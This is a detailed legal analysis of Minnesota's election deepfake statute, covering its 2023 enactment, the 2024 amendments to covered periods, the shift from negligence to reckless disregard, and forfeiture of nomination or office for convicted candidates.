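# Minnesota's 2024 Changes to Its Election Deepfake Law

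## The 2023 law and the case for and against changing it

Minnesota Statutes section 609.771 makes it a crime to spread a deepfake, meaning a realistic fabricated recording or image of a person, in order to influence an election. The legislature enacted the section in 2023 with almost no dissent and amended it a year later by narrow votes. The 2024 amendments changed the days on which the ban applies and what a defendant must know, and they made convicted state and local candidates lose their nomination or office. Rep. Zack Stephenson and Sen. Erin Maye Quade proposed the amendments. Both are members of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's affiliate of the Democratic Party, which then controlled both chambers. Their own bills did not become law, but the provisions passed as part of HF 4772, an elections omnibus bill that combined dozens of unrelated measures. It is therefore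 hard to tell from the final vote totals how much support the deepfake provisions had.

### The offence created in 2023

The original text is section 2 of the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58*, which began as House File (HF) 1370. Under it, an item is a deepfake only if it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe someone said or did something they did not, and if its production depended substantially on "technical means" rather than on another person's skill at impersonation. Video, sound recordings, photographs and electronic images can all qualify.

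The 2023 law made it a crime to disseminate a deepfake, or to contract to do so, within 90 days before an election, but not to make one. A prosecutor also had to prove that the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that the item was a deepfake, that the depicted person had not consented, and that the defendant meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. According to a guide to the law from the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, a deepfake can depict anyone who has not consented, not only a candidate.

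An ordinary first offence carries at most 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. If the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, the maximum rises to one year and $3,000. The highest penalty, up to five years in prison and $10,000, applies only to someone who offends within five years of an earlier conviction under the same section. A KSTP television report on the 2024 proposal, *Lawmakers already looking to strengthen new deepfake law*, gave five years and $10,000 as the penalty for disseminating election deepfakes but left out the requirement of a prior conviction.

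The law also lets the attorney general, a county or city attorney, the depicted person or an injured candidate bring a civil action to stop someone who is spreading a deepfake or seems about to. This may matter more in practice than the jail terms because, according to the Secretary of State's guide, an investigation might not finish before the vote.

The other two sections of the act dealt with sexual deepfakes, creating a right to sue and a separate crime. They contain several exemptions, including ones for research and matters of public interest. The election section has no such exemptions and no exception for parody, so satire depends almost entirely on the "reasonable person" test for protection.

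### A preventive law

Stephenson presented the election ban as a precaution. In February 2023, he told the House elections committee that the bill drew on laws in California and Texas, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Can deep fakes be regulated?*. The draft then covered only the 60 days before an election. Rep. Paul Torkelson, a Republican, asked whether that was long enough, since campaigns often try to define an opponent months ahead. Stephenson replied that restrictions on speech had to be narrowly tailored, meaning no broader than their purpose requires. The bill was meant to cover the last stretch of a campaign, when there is too little time to expose a fake and rebut it. By the time the bill reached the House floor, the period was 90 days.

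Several legislators asked whether there was a problem to solve. *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson's Verified Complaint* (Kohls and Franson, 2024), which opened a federal lawsuit against the law, gives the fullest account of those exchanges, with references to the hearing videos. Stephenson answered at the February hearing that he knew of no deepfake shortly before a Minnesota election and called this part of the bill "prophylactic". In March, he gave another committee an example from Ukraine, where a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. Maye Quade made a similar concession in the Senate, saying it would be wrong to raise the penalties without a concrete case of harm.

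On the House floor on 30 March, Rep. Anne Neu Brindley, a Republican, proposed an amendment to exclude most edited still images. She held up real campaign mailers, one of which appeared to show a candidate shredding a page marked "campaign promises". Stephenson answered that a still picture could deceive as well as a video, citing an image of a former president under arrest. The amendment failed on a voice vote. FOX 9's *'Deep fakes' law will make image-altering distribution illegal without consent in Minnesota* reported that Stephenson also read a speech on the dangers of the technology, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

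The House passed the bill unanimously that day. The Senate passed its version 64 to 1 on 10 May, a vote Ahmed (2023) described as nearly unanimous in *Minnesota lawmakers pass bill to criminalize people who share political and sexual deepfake images*. After negotiators reconciled the two versions, the House passed the final bill unanimously and the Senate passed it 66 to 1. Gov. Tim Walz signed it on 26 May 2023, and it took effect on 1 August.

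### The argument for going further

Stephenson's *HF 3625* (Minnesota Legislature, 2024) and Maye Quade's Senate File (SF) 3550 (Minnesota Legislature, 2024) came before committees in February 2024 and overlapped heavily. Each bill widened the definition of a deepfake, added the loss of nomination or office to the penalties, named the conventions and primaries before which the ban would apply, and let courts grant "equitable" relief, a broader category of court orders that includes injunctions. Only the Senate bill exempted websites, social media platforms, newspapers and broadcasters whose sole role was to distribute a prohibited political advertisement.

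Supporters now had an American case to cite, which they had lacked in 2023. Ahead of New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice told voters to save their vote for November. At a House hearing on 21 February, Stephenson told colleagues that the need to be aggressive had been "illustrated pretty dramatically", according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Lawmaker says ‘aggressive’ action needed to combat use of AI, deepfakes* (2024). Secretary of State Steve Simon, the state's chief elections officer, testified alongside him and described AI as an amplifier of older threats such as disinformation. He knew of no comparable call in Minnesota but said that officials could not count on being spared.

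The robocall was a good answer to the question legislators had asked Stephenson the year before, but a weaker argument for these particular amendments. If a machine produced the voice, a call like that already met most of the 2023 definition of the crime, because it was realistic, Biden had not consented, and it was evidently meant to keep people from voting. It was unclear whether "an election" included a presidential primary, and both bills clarified this by naming such primaries expressly.

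Mary Hartnett, executive director of the advocacy group Clean Elections Minnesota, gave a more general reason when she told the House committee that no truth-in-advertising rule applies to political advertisements. Section 609.771 closes only a small part of that gap, because it does not cover false claims in plain text, however damaging. The case for singling out deepfakes has to be that people treat a recording as evidence in a way they do not treat a slogan. David Fischer, of the same group, urged the Senate Elections Committee to pass SF 3550. Simon favoured strengthening the law there but took no position on specific penalties.

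The remaining consideration was timing, because Minnesotans would vote for president, Congress and the state House in November 2024. Maye Quade said afterwards, in Gray's *Minnesota expands elections-related deepfake prohibitions* (2024), that she had wanted the law "as tight as possible" before the election season.

### The argument against

Sen. Andrew Mathews, a Republican, raised the main objections at the Senate hearing. He said the new bill was "veering a lot closer to First Amendment issues" than the old law, and that the legislature was amending a statute no election had yet tested. The second claim is only partly right, because the law covers local candidates and Minneapolis, St. Paul and other cities held elections in November 2023. But no statewide election had taken place under the law, and legislators could not draw on any experience of where the original text had failed.

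Stephenson's reasoning from 2023 gave supporters a partial answer. If the harm comes from a fake that nobody can rebut in time, waiting for the law to be tested means waiting for the harm to occur. That is a fair reason to have a law, but a weaker reason to add heavier penalties before anyone had used it. Torkelson, the Republican who had once asked about a longer period, objected to increasing the penalties of an unused law and tried unsuccessfully to remove them.

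Mathews had raised his free-speech concern about the first bill as well. In March 2023 he asked whether it might cover cartoons and *Saturday Night Live* sketches, and Maye Quade assured him that it would not, because it applied only to content that depended on technical means. Her reply holds for sketches performed by costumed actors but not for satire made with AI, which depends on technical means and escapes the ban only if a reasonable viewer would not believe it. Kohls and Franson later based much of their lawsuit on a parody of that kind.

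Gray reported in July 2024 that some Republicans still found the law too ambiguous about edited photographs. Rep. Nolan West, a Republican whom the report describes as a proponent of both the 2023 bill and the 2024 changes, thought it would be interesting if anyone tried to prosecute the sort of Photoshop work that campaigns have done for years.

Both bills cleared their first committees on voice votes, the one in the House a divided one.

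### Into the omnibus

Neither bill went further on its own. Rep. Mike Freiberg, chair of the House elections committee, introduced HF 4772 on 11 March 2024, and Sen. Jim Carlson carried the Senate counterpart, SF 4729. Such bills combine other members' proposals. The Senate counsel's summary, *S.F. No. 4729* (Stangl, 2024), traces the Senate bill's opening section, on census workers' access to apartment buildings, to a separate bill by another senator. The deepfake provisions also came from separate bills.

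According to the legislative tracking site Plural, the House passed HF 4772 on 8 April and the Senate passed an amended version on 18 April. The House refused to accept the amended version, and the two chambers appointed a conference committee to write a common text. The Minnesota House of Representatives' agenda, *Conference Committee on HF4772* (2024), lists six conferees, all from the DFL: Freiberg, Emma Greenman and Bianca Virnig from the House, and Carlson, Bonnie Westlin and Liz Boldon from the Senate. Stephenson and Maye Quade, who had written the proposals, were not on the committee. Walz signed the bill on 17 May 2024, and it became chapter 112 of that year's laws.

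Two parts of the February proposals were dropped. The more important was the wider definition, which would have covered an item so realistic that a reasonable person would come away with a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" of what someone said or did than they would from the unaltered original. *S.F. No. 3550* (Stangl, 2024) would have added this to the existing test. The addition would probably have covered genuine footage altered to change its meaning, whereas the 2023 text required speech or conduct that never happened. The clause was gone from the House bill by 8 April, when the title of HF 4772 listed changes to subdivisions 2, 3 and 4 of section 609.771 but not to subdivision 1, which contains the definitions.

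The other loss was a severability clause, which said that if a court struck down one part of the section, the rest should stand. The clause seems to have lasted until the conference. On 9 May, Minnesota House Research (2024) drafted an amendment that rewrote the description of the crime and deleted section 65 of the House bill. Judging by its place in the sequence, section 65 was the new subdivision that held the clause. *2024 Elections Policy Bill* (Gehring and Stangl, 2024), the conferees' working table, proposed adopting that amendment and the remaining House deepfake sections.

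Neither document gives a reason for the deletion, and no sponsor appears to have publicly explained the narrower definition. Caution about free speech is a plausible motive for narrowing the definition, but this is a guess. In 2023 Maye Quade told senators that a misleadingly edited speech would not count as a deepfake, because it shows a speech the person did give, and the wider wording would have undercut that assurance. The Senate bill's broad exemption for media and platforms was also narrowed to cover only broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's advertisement.

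### Party lines or bipartisan support

Kohls and Franson wrote in their complaint that the 2024 bill, HF 4772, passed along party lines, but Gray reported that the deepfake changes "passed with broad bipartisan support".

The roll calls on the bill itself support the complaint almost completely. The journal of the Minnesota House of Representatives (2024) records that the bill passed 69 to 62 on 8 April. LegiScan's *Roll Call* for an amendment to the bill counts 68 Democrats and 63 Republicans voting, and the names in the journal show that every Democrat then voted for passage and every Republican but one voted against. The exception was Rep. Mary Franson, whom the journal lists among the yeas. She later swore in the complaint that she had voted against HF 4772 "multiple times", and she may well have done so at later stages. West, the Republican who praised the deepfake provisions, voted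 against passage.

The final votes were equally close. According to Vote Smart, a site that compiles legislators' votes, the House adopted the conference text 70 to 63 on 13 May, and the Senate did so 34 to 33 two days later. The DFL held 70 seats in the House and 34 in the Senate.

| Vote | Date | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF 1370, final Senate vote | 17 May 2023 | 66 | 1 |
| HF 4772, House passage | 8 April 2024 | 69 | 62 |
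| HF 4772, House, conference text | 13 May 2024 | 70 | 63 |
| HF 4772, Senate, conference text | 15 May 2024 | 34 | 33 |

None of this proves that Republicans opposed the deepfake changes, because members cast a single vote on the whole omnibus bill. *CH 112* (Erickson and Stangl, 2024) lists the bill's five parts as appropriations, election administration, a Minnesota Voting Rights Act, campaign finance, and the census and redistricting. The deepfake provisions take up one of about fifty rows in the conferees' table. MPR News' *House OKs Minnesota elections bill addressing voter lawsuits, deep fake penalties* (2024) gave most of its space to the voting rights act, which lets voters sue over discriminatory practices.

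In the floor debate, too, the Republican objections reported in the Minnesota Legislature's *Elections policy bill clears a divided House* (2024) were to the voting rights act, the counting of prisoners at their home addresses, and the lack of any Republican-sponsored bill in the package. The Minnesota Legislature's *Election conferees reach agreement on policy, budget provisions* mentions three Republican amendments that Freiberg said were in the final agreement, on voter-roll updates, candidates' proof of residence and candidates' loans to their own campaigns. West could therefore favour the deepfake changes and vote against the bill without contradicting himself.

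The same caution applies to the near-unanimous vote in 2023, because HF 1370 was also a package. Mathews suggested at the time that the election ban should be a separate bill, because the sections on sexual deepfakes would pass easily without it. Franson voted for the whole bill, and when she challenged the election ban in court, she said she had done so because of the sections on sexual deepfakes.

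## When the ban applies and what a person must know

The 2024 amendments rewrote much of subdivision 2 of section 609.771, which defines the offence. They made guilt harder to prove, because spreading a deepfake through mere carelessness is no longer a crime. Under the new wording, the ban does not apply for more than five weeks between the August primary and the start of voting for the November election, but it covers additional days before party conventions. The number of added days depends on a phrase the statute does not define.

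### From 90 days to the start of voting

The Minnesota Legislature's *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023) applied to dissemination "within 90 days before an election". The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 112--H.F.No. 4772*, the 2024 session law, replaced that period with two alternatives. The ban now applies only to dissemination in the 90 days before a party's "nominating convention" or after the start of absentee voting, which lets Minnesotans vote early by mail or in person. The absentee rule covers presidential nomination primaries and regular or special state and local primaries and general elections. It also covers the November vote for president, because Minnesota law treats the choice of presidential electors as part of a "state general election".

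The bills of February 2024 proposed different periods. *H. F. No. 3625* (Stephenson, Heintzeman and Bahner, 2024) proposed applying the ban for 30 days before conventions, primaries and special elections, and 90 days before a general election. A summary of SF 3550 (Minnesota Legislature, 2024) gives the same 30 days for conventions and primaries, as does a third bill, *SF 4029* (Minnesota Legislature, 2024). On 18 February, House staff drafted an amendment that raised the 30-day periods to 90 (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2024). The Senate's April text, as described in *HF 4772* (Stangl, 2024), instead kept 30 days for conventions but tied the period before a primary to absentee voting.

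| Version | Conventions | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 law | Not mentioned | 90 days, if a primary is "an election" | 90 days |
| HF 3625 as introduced | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| HF 3625 as amended | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Senate text, April 2024 | 30 days | Start of absentee voting | 90 days |
| 2024 law | 90 days | Start of absentee voting | Start of absentee voting |

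The final wording comes from an amendment that Minnesota House research staff drafted for the conference committee on the evening of 9 May. The amendment combined the House's 90 days for conventions with the Senate's absentee rule for primaries. It also extended the absentee rule to general elections, which no earlier version in the table had done. Absentee voting normally opens 46 days before an election, so this change cut the period before a general election roughly in half.

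No sponsor appears to have explained the cut publicly. One possible reason is that a ban confined to the weeks of voting is easier to defend constitutionally as a narrow restriction on speech. Stephenson's original bill had covered only 60 days. But that reasoning does little to justify a ban in the 90 days before a convention, when most voters have no ballot to cast. The cut is also hard to reconcile with Stephenson's argument that the law should stop fakes that appear too late to rebut, because a fake posted the day before absentee voting opens leaves almost no time for a correction to reach the first voters.

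### The 2024 calendar

The table uses the 2024 calendar to compare the first day of each period under the old and new wording, although the amendments were not in force for the whole year. It counts a primary as "an election" under the old law and, for now, includes every convention.

| Event in 2024 | Date | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential primary | 5 March | 6 December 2023 | 19 January |
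| Republican state convention | 17–18 May | None | 17 February |
| DFL state convention | 31 May–2 June | None | 2 March |
| Republican National Convention | 15–18 July | None | 16 April |
| State primary | 13 August | 15 May | 28 June |
| Democratic National Convention | 19–22 August | None | 21 May |
| General election | 5 November | 7 August | 20 September |

Suppose someone posted a fake recording of a state House candidate on 1 September 2024, 65 days before the general election. The 2023 law would have covered the post, but it seems to fall outside the new ban because the primary and both national conventions were over and absentee voting for November would not open for another 19 days. The same seems true of any other post made between the end of the Democratic convention and 19 September. If that convention does not count, the uncovered period would begin on 14 August.

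The natural reading is that each period ends with its election, and that reading is much more likely to prevail. A prosecutor could try to close the gap by reading the absentee clause very literally, since it gives a starting point but no end, and 1 September is "after the start" of the absentee period that preceded the August primary. But the period would then never end, and the separate 90-day rule for conventions would have almost no purpose. Courts also generally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

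Two other uncertainties could matter more in practice. Neither version of the law requires the deepfake to concern the same contest that opens the period. On a literal reading, the ban would cover a fake about the November presidential race during absentee voting for a state primary, and a special election in one town might open the period for the whole state. The section also does not define "disseminate". Anyone who reposted the recording on 21 September would be within the covered period, but it is unclear whether the original poster would commit a crime merely by leaving it online.

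Some official guidance did not match the new dates. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), a flyer that links to the 2023 statute, gives the period as 90 days before an election. The office may well have produced it before the amendments passed. A reader who relied on it in September 2024 would have thought the ban already applied.

### What counts as a nominating convention

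The current text of Minnesota's *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines "candidate", "deep fake" and "depicted individual" but not "nominating convention". This is a problem because Minnesota's major parties do not choose their nominees for governor, the legislature or Congress at conventions. Convention delegates endorse a candidate, but voters choose the nominee in the August primary and sometimes reject the endorsed candidate.

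On a strict reading, an ordinary endorsing convention is not a nominating convention. The national conventions clearly are, since delegates there nominate candidates for president and vice president. In their lawsuit, Kohls and Franson treated the Democratic National Convention as a covered event. They had a reason to read the law broadly, because people who challenge a criminal statute before being charged need to show that it could apply to them. But the statute's wording supports their reading on this point, and its definition of "candidate" includes people seeking federal office.

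There is also a good argument for including state conventions. Legislators writing a Minnesota election law presumably had Minnesota's conventions in mind, and an endorsement can decide a race if the other contenders withdraw. In presidential years, the major parties' state conventions also literally nominate people, because state law has party conventions choose the nominees for presidential elector. If endorsing conventions count, it is hard to see why only the statewide ones would. Parties also hold county, legislative district and congressional district conventions, many earlier in the spring, and the statute does not limit the phrase to any level.

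Whether the covered period grew or shrank depends largely on how the law is read. The old wording covered 238 days of 2024 if primaries count as elections. Had the new wording applied all year, it would have covered 138 days if no conventions count, 217 if only the two national conventions count, 225 if only the two state conventions count, and 259 if all four do. These totals exclude local and special elections and include days up to the day before each event.

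In the 2023 law, "an election" probably included primaries as well as general elections. That law's definition of a candidate already included people seeking a nomination, and a news report on HF 3625 from the Minnesota House of Representatives described the existing law as covering the 90 days before "a primary or general election". The new law therefore probably covers fewer days than the old one unless both state and national conventions count, and even then it does not cover 1 September. If "an election" meant only a general election, the old law covered only 90 days in total, and the new law is broader on every reading.

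Another weakness of the convention clause is that the legislature added conventions to the covered period but not to the intent requirement. The prosecutor must still prove an intent to injure a candidate or to influence the result of an election. A fake recording meant to turn delegates against someone seeking endorsement would meet the first test. A fake tribute from a popular former governor, made to help one contender win the endorsement, might meet neither, because it need not be meant to injure anyone and a vote among delegates may not be "an election".

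### From "should know" to "reckless disregard"

Under the 2023 law, a person could be guilty without knowing that an item was fake if they "reasonably should know" it was. This is a negligence standard, based on what a sensible person would have realised, regardless of what the defendant thought. The 2024 law requires that the person "knows or acts with reckless disregard about whether" the item is a deepfake. The section does not define reckless disregard, but in free-speech cases the term normally means that the speaker was aware of a serious risk of falsehood and went ahead anyway.

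For example, a retired teacher receives a video in October in which a candidate for county sheriff promises to stop investigating burglaries. The lips do not quite match the words, and several comments underneath call it AI-generated. The teacher watches it once on a phone, does not read the comments, believes it, and reposts it, hoping the other candidate will win. A jury could have convicted the teacher under the 2023 law by finding that a reasonable person would have noticed the signs, but it should acquit under the 2024 law because the teacher never suspected the video was fake.

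If a friend had written to the teacher beforehand that the video looked fake, and the teacher had replied that it was worth posting anyway because the election was so close, that exchange would be strong evidence of reckless disregard. The teacher could then be guilty under either version. The new standard mainly protects people who are fooled by a deepfake and share it, and they may well outnumber the people who make deepfakes. It does little for someone who creates a realistic parody, because that person knows how it was made.

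HF 3625 did not contain this change. The Minnesota Legislature's amended version, posted in March, still had "reasonably should know", but Stangl's summary shows that the Senate's omnibus text had "reckless disregard" by 23 April. *Counterman v. Colorado*, which the US Supreme Court decided a month after Walz signed the 2023 law, may have influenced the Senate. The court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to convict someone of making threats. The case was not about elections or deepfakes, but it made a negligence standard for a speech crime look hard to defend.

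The grammar of the rewritten subdivision still leaves unclear whether the knowledge requirement also applies to consent. The Minnesota Secretary of State's flyer on the old law read it that way, describing a person who knew or should have known that the item was a deepfake made without the depicted individual's consent. On that reading, a volunteer who honestly believed that a candidate had approved an AI-generated video would now have a defence. If the requirement applies only to whether the item is a deepfake, the volunteer's belief would not matter.

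### "Malicious intent"

Both versions of the law require an intent "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election"; the 2024 amendments only renumbered that clause. Maye Quade has described the law as requiring "malicious intent", but neither version uses those words, and a person can intend to influence a result without malice. A supporter who invents a flattering speech to help a favourite candidate win meets the requirement, as does someone who fabricates a confession by an opponent.

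The description is more accurate if "malicious" is read in light of defamation law, where "actual malice" means that a speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test is close to the new standard, but it concerns what a person knew rather than what they wanted to achieve. Neither version of the law expressly exempts people who share a deepfake only to warn others about it, but they should be safe under both because they lack the required intent.

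### Broadcasters and court orders

The 2024 law also added an exemption for a broadcaster or cable television system that disseminates a deepfake "produced by a candidate" when federal law requires it to. The federal Communications Act requires a station that sells or gives airtime to one candidate to offer equal opportunities to that candidate's opponents, and the station may not censor what they put on air. Stations must also give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. Without the exemption, a station that knew an advertisement contained a deepfake could have faced conflicting state and federal duties.

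The exemption probably changes little, because federal law would normally override a state prosecution in that situation anyway. It protects the station but not the candidate, who can still be guilty. It also does not cover advertisements from parties or independent groups, which stations are free to refuse, or anything on social media or in newspapers.

Earlier drafts contained much broader exemptions. HF 3625 began with the same broad exemption for media and platforms as the Senate bill, but the February amendment that lengthened the covered periods also deleted it. The Senate's April text would have protected news organisations that showed a deepfake as part of genuine news coverage, as long as they acknowledged doubts about its authenticity, but the conference committee removed that protection. A television station that airs a deepfake to expose it must therefore rely on its lack of intent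 to harm a candidate or influence the vote.

In subdivision 4, the legislature changed "injunctive relief" to "injunctive or equitable relief". An injunction is already a form of equitable relief, so the added words must refer to other equitable orders, such as cancelling a contract to distribute a deepfake or making someone give up the profits from it. They do not create a right to damages, which are a different kind of remedy. The legislature did not change who may sue.

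These lawsuits depend on the definition of the crime, so the shorter period before a general election limits civil cases as well as prosecutions. A candidate who found a fake on 1 September could no longer argue that spreading it was already illegal. The candidate would have to persuade a judge that the person responsible was about to break the law by spreading it after 20 September.

### When the changes took effect

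Section 76 of chapter 112, which rewrote the offence, took effect on 1 July 2024. The chapter gives that date for its sections on penalties and court orders but gives no date for section 76. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *645.02 Effective Date and Time of Laws*, "an act having appropriation items" takes effect on 1 July unless it specifies another date. Chapter 112 has such items, including $200,000 to reimburse local governments for temporary polling places on college campuses. *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024), a note by the consultancy State and Federal Communications, gave 1 August as the effective date of the changes. That is the usual default for a Minnesota law without its own date, but it does not cover acts with appropriation items.

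The missing effective date looks like a drafting oversight. Both HF 3625 and the Senate's April text would have put the new offence into effect on 1 July, but the conference amendment replaced the whole section and omitted the date. The difference would have affected only deepfakes spread during July 2024. If a primary counted as an election, the 13 August primary put all of July within the covered period under both the old and new wording. The date would then have mattered mainly to someone who had shared a deepfake carelessly, which was a crime under the old wording but not under the new.

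## Loss of nomination or office after a conviction

Before July 2024, a candidate convicted under section 609.771 faced the same jail term and fine as anyone else. For crimes committed since 1 July 2024, a convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or office, as Erickson and Stangl note. The legislature added this penalty by linking section 609.771 to two older sections, 211B.17 and 211B.18, which since 1988 have provided for forfeiture when a candidate commits a campaign offence such as bribing voters or falsely claiming an endorsement.

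### From conviction to vacancy

When a candidate who won office is convicted under Minnesota's election deepfake law, the court "must enter a supplemental judgment" declaring the office forfeited, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, the official text of section 609.771. This ruling is added to the conviction, and the size of the fine makes no difference. Suppose a candidate posted a cloned recording in mid-October 2024 of her opponent promising a donor to close the county hospital, then won a state House seat that November. If a jury convicted her of an ordinary first offence the following June and the judge fined her $300, she would still forfeit the seat.

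Section 211B.17, as amended in 2024 and reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Forfeiture of Nomination or Office; Circumstances Where Not Forfeited* (2026), sets out the remaining steps. The court sends a transcript of the supplemental judgment to the filing officer, the official who accepts candidates' papers for that office. The office then becomes vacant, and other laws determine who fills it. For a legislative seat, the governor calls a special election. A school board appoints a replacement if less than two years of the term remain. Neither section postpones the forfeiture while the candidate appeals, though a court might.

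Halvorsen would have lost the nomination instead if the conviction had come before election day. A conviction that early is unlikely when the fake is posted only weeks before the vote, but a case about a fake posted before a spring convention could finish in time.

Section 211B.17 also covers an offence by "another individual" if the candidate knew of it, consented to it or connived at it. In *Derus v. Higgins* (1996), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to an outsider's conduct when nobody had alleged wrongdoing by the candidate or by anyone acting with her consent. The outcome would be less clear if Halvorsen's campaign manager had posted the recording with her knowledge and only the manager stood trial. Section 609.771 requires the candidate's own conviction, and a court would probably insist on one, since removing someone from office without a trial raises an obvious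 due-process problem.

### Trivial offences and good faith

Section 211B.17 contains an exception, set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Forfeiture of Nomination or Office; Circumstances Where Not Forfeited* (2023). A candidate remains convicted but keeps the nomination or office if the court finds that forfeiture would be unjust and that the offence either was trivial or arose from an accidental miscalculation or other reasonable cause and not from a lack of good faith.

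It is doubtful that the exception protects someone convicted over a deepfake. It begins "In a trial for a violation of this chapter", meaning chapter 211B, but the deepfake law, section 609.771, is in chapter 609, the criminal code. In 2024 the legislature added "or section 609.771" once to the forfeiture rule and three times to section 211B.18, but not to the exception. A prosecutor would argue that the omission was deliberate.

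The candidate probably has the better argument. The forfeiture rule that now names section 609.771 opens with "Except as provided in subdivision 2", and those words would have no effect in a deepfake case if the exception applied only to chapter 211B. Section 609.771 also requires forfeiture "in accordance with section 211B.17", which refers to the whole section, including subdivision 2. Minnesota's courts have also read such penalties narrowly. In *Dart v. Erickson* (1933), the state supreme court called for "strict construction" of the campaign law then in force because it added the loss of a nomination or office to the ordinary criminal penalties. No court appears to have ruled on how the exception applies to deepfakes.

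If it applies, the part about trivial offences is likely to matter most. A candidate who sent a deepfake to forty followers and deleted it within an hour could plausibly call the offence trivial. Anyone convicted will have acted knowingly or recklessly, so they will struggle to show good faith, except perhaps by proving an honest mistake about consent.

### Who can remove a legislator

Halvorsen has another defence, because Minnesota's constitution makes each legislative chamber the judge of its own members' election and eligibility. The leading case arose from a 1978 election in which Robert Pavlak, a Republican, beat Rep. Arnold Kempe by 321 votes after Pavlak's campaign distributed at least 1,800 copies of a newspaper editorial. According to the editorial, Kempe had voted only four times in more than 300 opportunities, when he had voted in 1,469 of 1,798 roll calls. A group of voters challenged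 the result through an election contest, a civil lawsuit.

In *Scheibel v. Pavlak* (1979), Chief Justice Sheran wrote that the House had final authority and the court could only advise it. The majority considered the violation deliberate, serious and material, but disagreed among themselves about the trial judge's finding that Pavlak had acted in good faith. A week later the House excluded him. Pavlak lost the special election that followed, and the DFL gained control of the House, according to MPR's *House hearing on Robert Pavlak unseating* (1979).

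On that reasoning, a criminal court could fine or jail Halvorsen but could not vacate her seat. The supplemental judgment would at most give the House a strong reason to act. A prosecutor could reply that the legislature consented to the procedure when it passed the forfeiture law, but Sheran described the power as one that a chamber may not delegate to the courts or share with them. That same year, the Oregon Attorney General's *Opinion No. 79-30* (1979) similarly concluded that a court could not decide whether a successful legislative candidate should lose the election over a false campaign statement.

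Minnesota's statute on election contests expressly preserves each chamber's power (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025). Sections 211B.17 and 609.771 have no such clause, but the constitution would prevail without one. Mayors, county officials, and legislative nominees who have not yet won a seat have no equivalent protection.

Candidates for Congress can go to jail under section 609.771, but the forfeiture clause covers only candidates for "state or local office". No sponsor appears to have explained this limit, but it has an obvious constitutional reason. The US Constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its members' elections and qualifications, and in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) the US Supreme Court held that states cannot add their own qualifications. Section 211B.17 refers simply to "a candidate", but a prosecutor who used it against a member of Congress would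 face the same constitutional problem.

### How long the disqualification lasts

A conviction also disqualifies a person from certain appointments. In their complaint, Kohls and Franson call this a "permanent ban on eligibility for future offices". They quote most of the disqualification clause and add "Forever.", but leave out the phrase that follows the quoted text, "in accordance with section 211B.18", which brings in a time limit.

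That limit appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Disqualified Candidate Not to Hold Various Positions* (2024). The bar lasts for the term of the office contested in the election where the offence occurred, which is two years for a state House seat. It applies only to filling vacancies, so it mainly stops officials from appointing an ousted colleague to the position they just lost. It has almost no effect on Halvorsen's own seat, because voters fill legislative vacancies.

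A candidate who forfeits an office could run in the special election to fill it. Pavlak tried this in 1979, and the secretary of state refused his papers under an older law that barred offenders from being "appointed or elected" to the vacancy. Chief Justice Sheran held in *Pavlak v. Growe* (1979) that the legislature may annul an unfair election but may not keep the offender out of the next one, because the state constitution guarantees eligibility to almost every adult voter. The state's lawyers had warned that letting offenders run again put candidates in a "no-lose" situation. The court answered that prosecutors could still charge them.

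The wording of section 211B.18, enacted nine years later, fits that ruling. It omits "or elected" and has a separate rule for offices whose qualifications the legislature may set under article XII, section 3, of the state constitution, which concerns local government. A convicted person is "not qualified" to fill a vacancy in one of those offices, and so may be barred from filling it by special election as well as by appointment.

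| Route back into office | During the term | After the term |
|---|---|---|
| Special election for the same legislative seat | Open | Open |
| Appointment to a vacancy in the same office | Closed | Open |
| Appointment to a vacancy in a local office | Closed | Open |
| Special election for a vacancy in a local office | Possibly closed | Open |
| Regular election to any state or local office | Open | Open |

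Franson's lawyers have partly moved towards this reading. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) described a convicted candidate as disqualified from "running" for state or local office again. Six months later, *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (Seaton, Dickey and colleagues, 2025) instead described the candidate as ineligible for future appointment, although its opening summary still refers to disqualification from "any public office".

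### The dispute over the penalty

Torkelson tried to delete the new penalties from Stephenson's bill, arguing that taking people off a ballot was "weaponizing" the law in a way members had not intended when they voted for it in 2023. According to the Minnesota Legislature, Stephenson answered that a candidate who knowingly acts illegally to win office needs harsh treatment.

His answer is persuasive for someone like Halvorsen, who would willingly pay $300 for a seat in the House. Minnesota's supreme court had reasoned similarly in *Saari v. Gleason* (1914), a case about the mayor of Eveleth, holding that annulling an election stops a winner from "reaping the benefit of his own wrong". But his bill still had the old negligence standard, so it would also have removed careless candidates. The later change to recklessness made the law fit his defence better.

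The argument works less well for Franson. She was running for the state House in July 2024 when she reposted Kohls's video, which imitated Kamala Harris's voice and concerned the presidential race. The penalty clause does not require the deepfake to concern the candidate's own contest, so a conviction could have made her forfeit a seat that the video had not helped her win. *Saari* and *Pavlak v. Growe* justify annulling an election on the ground that the violation tainted it. Without that connection, forfeiture looks more like an extra qualification for office, and the legislature may not add qualifications for its own members under *Pavlak v. Growe*.

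Franson herself objects that forfeiture discards the result of a free and fair election and punishes protected political speech. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because voters could re-elect her in the special election, knowing about the conviction. Still, she would have to win the seat twice, and her constituents would have no representative in the meantime.

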